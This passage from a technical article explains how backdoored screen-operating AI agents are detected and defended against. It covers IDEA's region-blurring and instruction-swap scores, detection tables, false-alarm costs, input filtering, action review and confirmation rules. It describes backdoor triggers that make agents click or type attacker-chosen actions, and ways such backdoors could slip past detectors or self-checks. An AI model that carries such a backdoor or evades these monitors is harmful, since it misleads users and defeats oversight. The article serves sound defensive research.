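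To measure the screen's influence, IDEA picks up to four regions that seem to affect the action, blurs them one at a time, and records the largest change in the agent's state. If one of the regions contains a trigger, blurring it should stop the trigger from controlling the agent, and the state should change sharply.

Large movements also occur on clean steps. Blurring the search box makes it hard to click the search box, and an unusual screen makes both measurements larger. IDEA therefore compares each step with clean steps that are equally far from the average clean state. This gives two numbers, in units of the normal variation between clean steps:

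u = how far the effect of removing a region lies above the clean level

v = how far the effect of changing the instruction lies below the clean level

score = √(max(u, 0)² + max(v, 0)²)

An abnormal value of either number can trigger an alarm, even when the other is normal. In one example with the fixed-click backdoor, u was 4.40 and v was 5.54, giving a score of 7.07, far above that agent's threshold of 0.64.

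To save time, IDEA takes these measurements only if a preliminary distance check shows that the original state is somewhat unusual. The check selects about 5% of clean steps and 98% to 100% of triggered ones.

When IDEA raises an alarm, it passes the step to a person, along with the proposed action and the suspect region. It doesn't have the agent retry, because the backdoor could fire again. For the backdoor that clicks on its trigger, the centre of the suspect region was inside the trigger in 91.0% of correct alarms.

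### The two effects in numbers

Kou and colleagues support the design with a short proof. Let a* be the attacker's action, and suppose that the trigger is in a different part of the screen from the element the user asked for. The proof makes two assumptions:

- With the trigger on the screen, the agent gives a* a probability of at least 1 − ε, both under the original instruction and under every substitute.
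- Removing the trigger's region lowers that probability to at most p₀ + ε′, where p₀ is the probability of a* on a clean screen and ε′ allows for a small error.

If an "effect" is the change in the logarithm of the probability of a*, then

instruction effect ≤ log(1 / (1 − ε))

region effect ≥ log((1 − ε) / (p₀ + ε′))

The first bound holds because the probability is between 1 − ε and 1 for every instruction, so the ratio of two such probabilities can't exceed 1 / (1 − ε). The second bound is the lowest possible probability with the trigger divided by the highest possible probability without it.

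Suppose ε = 0.02 and p₀ + ε′ = 0.05. Changing the instruction then has an effect of at most log(1 / 0.98), about 0.02. Removing the trigger has an effect of at least log(0.98 / 0.05), about 2.98, which is nearly 150 times as large.

On a clean step, the instruction has far more influence. Suppose the agent clicks the search box with probability 0.95 when the user asks for the search box, and with probability 0.01 when the user asks for the basket. The instruction effect is then log 95, or about 4.55.

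The first assumption is almost the same as the earlier definition of universality over instructions, but it requires a high probability instead of certainty. The proof therefore mainly shows what follows if a backdoor is universal. The proof is also about probabilities, whereas IDEA measures movements of the decision state, and a small change in probability does not guarantee a small movement. Kou and colleagues treat the link between the two as a hypothesis and test it by experiment.

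### Results on five backdoors

The main test used recorded steps from Android tasks and the five backdoored copies of Qwen2.5-VL-3B described earlier. Kou and colleagues set each detector to flag at most 1% of clean steps, then repeated the test at 0.5%. The table gives the percentage of attacks detected, averaged over 20 random divisions of the clean data. It counts only steps on which the agent carried out the attacker's action. "Distance" is IDEA's preliminary check used alone, with a stricter threshold.

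| What the backdoor does | IDEA, 1% | Distance, 1% | IDEA, 0.5% | Distance, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks a fixed point | 100.0 | 99.9 | 97.8 | 98.3 |
| Clicks a pop-up banner | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 97.7 |
| Types the attacker's text | 99.9 | 100.0 | 97.6 | 99.1 |
| Clicks on the trigger | 96.2 | 53.2 | 70.2 | 27.6 |
| Responds to a faint pattern over the whole screen | 89.8 | 89.1 | 56.9 | 71.3 |

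For three of the five backdoors, IDEA has almost no advantage at the 1% target, because the triggers push the agent's state so far from normal that the distance check finds nearly all of them.

The backdoor that clicks on its trigger leaves the state much closer to normal, perhaps because the agent usually clicks visible objects. The change of instruction still detected 96.5% of these attacks when used without the region measurement, while the region measurement detected 43.5% without the change of instruction.

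The whole-screen backdoor gave the opposite result, with 17.8% detected from the instruction alone and 94.9% from the regions alone. Kou and colleagues had trained it to let the agent follow a new instruction even when the trigger was present, so changing the instruction did little to expose it.

Detection of the two harder backdoors falls sharply at the 0.5% target because so few clean steps determine the threshold. If the defender reserves 300 clean steps to set it, the threshold is the third-highest score among them at a 1% target, but the highest at 0.5%. One odd clean screen can then raise the threshold above the scores of many real attacks.

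Kou and colleagues chose the scoring formula after seeing results for these five backdoors, which probably makes the table somewhat flattering. They then fixed the formula and tried it on two new models:

| New model | IDEA | Distance check | Earlier version of IDEA's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, new whole-screen noise trigger | 97.5 | 99.8 | 22.8 |
| OS-Atlas-Base-7B, clicks on the trigger | 88.3 | 30.1 | 94.8 |

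IDEA was the only detector that did well on both models, though it was not the best on either. It flagged 0.9% of clean steps on the first model and 0.8% on the second.

The distance check adds 0.034 seconds to an agent step that takes 0.65 seconds. The full measurements take another 0.79 seconds, but few clean steps need them, so clean steps take 9% to 10% longer on average. A triggered step takes about twice as long as usual. By comparison, a detector that reruns the agent on many corrupted versions of the screenshot took 13 to 15 seconds per step.

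### False alarms over a day

At a 1% false-alarm rate, an agent that takes 10,000 clean steps a day would cause 100 false alarms a day. The measured rates were slightly lower, at 0.6% to 0.8%, which would mean 60 to 80 a day. In the worst of the 20 divisions of the data, IDEA flagged 7 of 298 clean steps, which would mean about 235 a day. If a person needs 30 seconds to check each alarm, 80 alarms would take 40 minutes and 235 would take nearly two hours.

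Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often triggers appear. The share of alarms that are real is

real share = attacks detected / (attacks detected + false alarms)

Suppose the agent clicks on a trigger in 10 of its 10,000 steps. At the 1% target, IDEA would detect between 9 and 10 of them and also flag about 80 clean steps, so roughly one alarm in nine would be real. If there were only one attack a day, about one alarm in 84 would be real, and whoever reviews the alarms may well start dismissing them without looking.

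With the 0.5% target, IDEA would raise 20 to 30 false alarms a day at the measured rate of 0.2% to 0.3%, but it would catch only 7 of the 10 attacks.

The false alarms would also come in clusters, because all of them fell on clean screens that the distance check had found unusual. IDEA flagged about one in seven of those screens. At that rate, an agent that spent a whole day in a program where every screen looked unusual would trigger about 1,400 false alarms. The 1% limit holds only if the day's screens resemble the ones the defender used to set the threshold. Heavy image compression, inverted colours and four other artificial changes seem harmless, though, since they left the false-alarm rate at 0.9% or below.

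### Where the signal is weaker

IDEA needs access to the weights, so a company that rents a proprietary model could not run it as designed. Kou and colleagues suggest approximating it by sending the model extra queries, which would be slower and less precise.

They tested all five backdoors on only one small model, and every other model they used comes from the same Qwen family. On one of these, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, IDEA detected 92.1% of fixed clicks with a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, while the distance check detected all of them with a false-alarm rate of 1.3%. IDEA also needs about 400 clean steps to set its thresholds. With 200, detection of the whole-screen backdoor fell to 71.5%. They also did not test an attacker who designs a backdoor to avoid both measurements.

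An alarm does not prove that the model has a backdoor, because a persuasive pop-up can also make the agent ignore its instruction. Telling the two causes apart requires comparing the model with a clean copy. The agent's owner would probably want to stop the step in either case.

A more basic limit is that replacing the instruction can keep an instruction-dependent backdoor from activating. Suppose a backdoor activates only when the user asks to pay a bill and a certain logo is on the screen. When IDEA substitutes "Click on the 'Help' element", the backdoor doesn't activate, so the agent follows the new instruction as a clean agent would, and v looks normal. Blurring the logo might still expose the backdoor, but if the trigger is only a word in the request, there is no region of the screen to blur.

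Kou and colleagues restricted their method to visual triggers and did not test this case, so the argument is an inference. STRIP has a similar limitation, as the backdoors it has most trouble detecting are those that work only on certain inputs. Limiting a backdoor in this way gives the attacker fewer chances to use it but makes it harder to detect with this kind of test.

### Filtering the input

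Another defence is to remove the trigger before the model receives it. Ye and colleagues suggest searching screenshots for patches with unusual visual statistics. This might find the patch of noise they used as a trigger, but they point out that a trigger can also be an icon or text that looks as if it belongs on the screen.

Text filters have the same problem. The filter ONION looks for words that make a sentence less fluent. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* reports that ONION ranked the nonsense trigger "cf" as the most suspicious word in a request, but ranked ordinary triggers such as "update" about 21st on average. ONION also reduced the success of Cheng and colleagues' phone backdoors only slightly.

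Some defences designed for classifiers search the model for a backdoor before anyone uses it, instead of filtering the input. Neural Cleanse, for example, checks for each label whether a suspiciously small change to the picture is enough to produce it. This suits targeted misclassification because a classifier has a fixed set of labels, such as the ten in a digit reader. Luo and colleagues point out that such a search is not feasible when an agent's outputs are open-ended. None of the defences they tested effectively suppressed their notification backdoor.

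Altering the screenshot can disable a trigger, but it can also make the agent worse on clean steps. In the IDEA experiments, Kou and colleagues once forgot to shrink the screenshots as they had during training. The new whole-screen trigger failed on all 1,000 steps, but the agent succeeded on only about 60% of clean steps, compared with about 90% at the usual size.

### Reviewing the action

A reviewer can instead check whether the agent's behaviour fits the request. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* describes ReAgent, a method that compares each action with the thought the agent wrote before it. After the task, ReAgent also has the agent reconstruct the user's instruction from its thoughts, then compares the reconstruction with the original. If the user asked to update a database record and the reconstruction mentions deleting rows, a backdoor has probably been triggered.

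In tests on text agents that ran system commands, edited databases and shopped, ReAgent missed 2% to 48% of attacks. It wrongly flagged 3% to 24% of normal behaviour, and did worst on shopping. Some false alarms came from trivial differences between the request and the reconstruction, such as "below $40.00" versus "within my price range".

ReAgent would probably miss a universal redirect in a modular agent, because the planner's description is correct even when the click is wrong. To catch the mismatch, the reviewer has to look at the screenshot and find the described element, such as a search box, for itself.

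The reviewer should also be a different model from the agent. Kou and colleagues asked the backdoored agents whether the screenshot or their own action looked suspicious. At a 1% false-alarm target, this check caught 48.1% of attacks that used a pop-up, but only 0.3% of clicks on the trigger.

A separate language model did much better in the tests for *AdapAction*, where it caught nearly all fixed harmful actions. But according to Kou and colleagues, it detected only 38% of harmful actions chosen to fit the task, and it wrongly flagged 28% of clean actions.

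### Confirming steps that cannot be undone

A confirmation rule requires the user's approval for an action based on its consequences, regardless of its cause. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent system in which developers sort actions into three groups. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button may or may not be reversible, so a language model determines whether approval is needed.

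A redirected click falls into the uncertain group, and the language model would probably allow a harmless-looking click on a product picture. The rule could still stop a later step in the same attack, such as an upload.

The check has to be outside the agent's model. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes an agent that can act only through monitored tools, which can refuse an action before it reaches the computer. In *VeriOS* (2025), by contrast, the agent's own model judges whether the situation is normal or whether it should ask the user:

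(judgement, action) = agent(instruction, screenshot)

This may work well when a model without a backdoor is given a confusing screen. But an attacker could train a backdoored model to classify screens containing the trigger as normal.

The table compares the four approaches. Entries with "probably" are inferences, because no study tested all four on the same backdoors.

| Defence | What it needs | Universal redirect | Harmful action that fits the request |
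|---|---|---|---|
| Input filtering | Control of what the model receives | May remove noise, but probably not an ordinary icon | Probably fails if the trigger is an ordinary word |
| Changing the instruction (IDEA) | The weights and about 400 clean steps | Detected 96.2% at a 1% target | Probably weaker if the backdoor depends on the request |
| Action review | A separate model that can see the screen | Probably good, if the reviewer can locate elements well | Detected 38%, with 28% false alarms |
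| Confirmation | A check outside the agent | Probably allows the click, but can stop serious later steps | Works only if the user notices the problem |

A company could reduce the number of alarms that people have to check by combining IDEA with a confirmation rule, for example by pausing the agent only when IDEA flags a step that also counts as risky under the rule. If 5% of IDEA's 80 daily false alarms fell on risky steps, a person would have only 4 to check a day. The agent would still make redirected clicks on product pictures, and the company would have to accept their consequences up to the next risky step.
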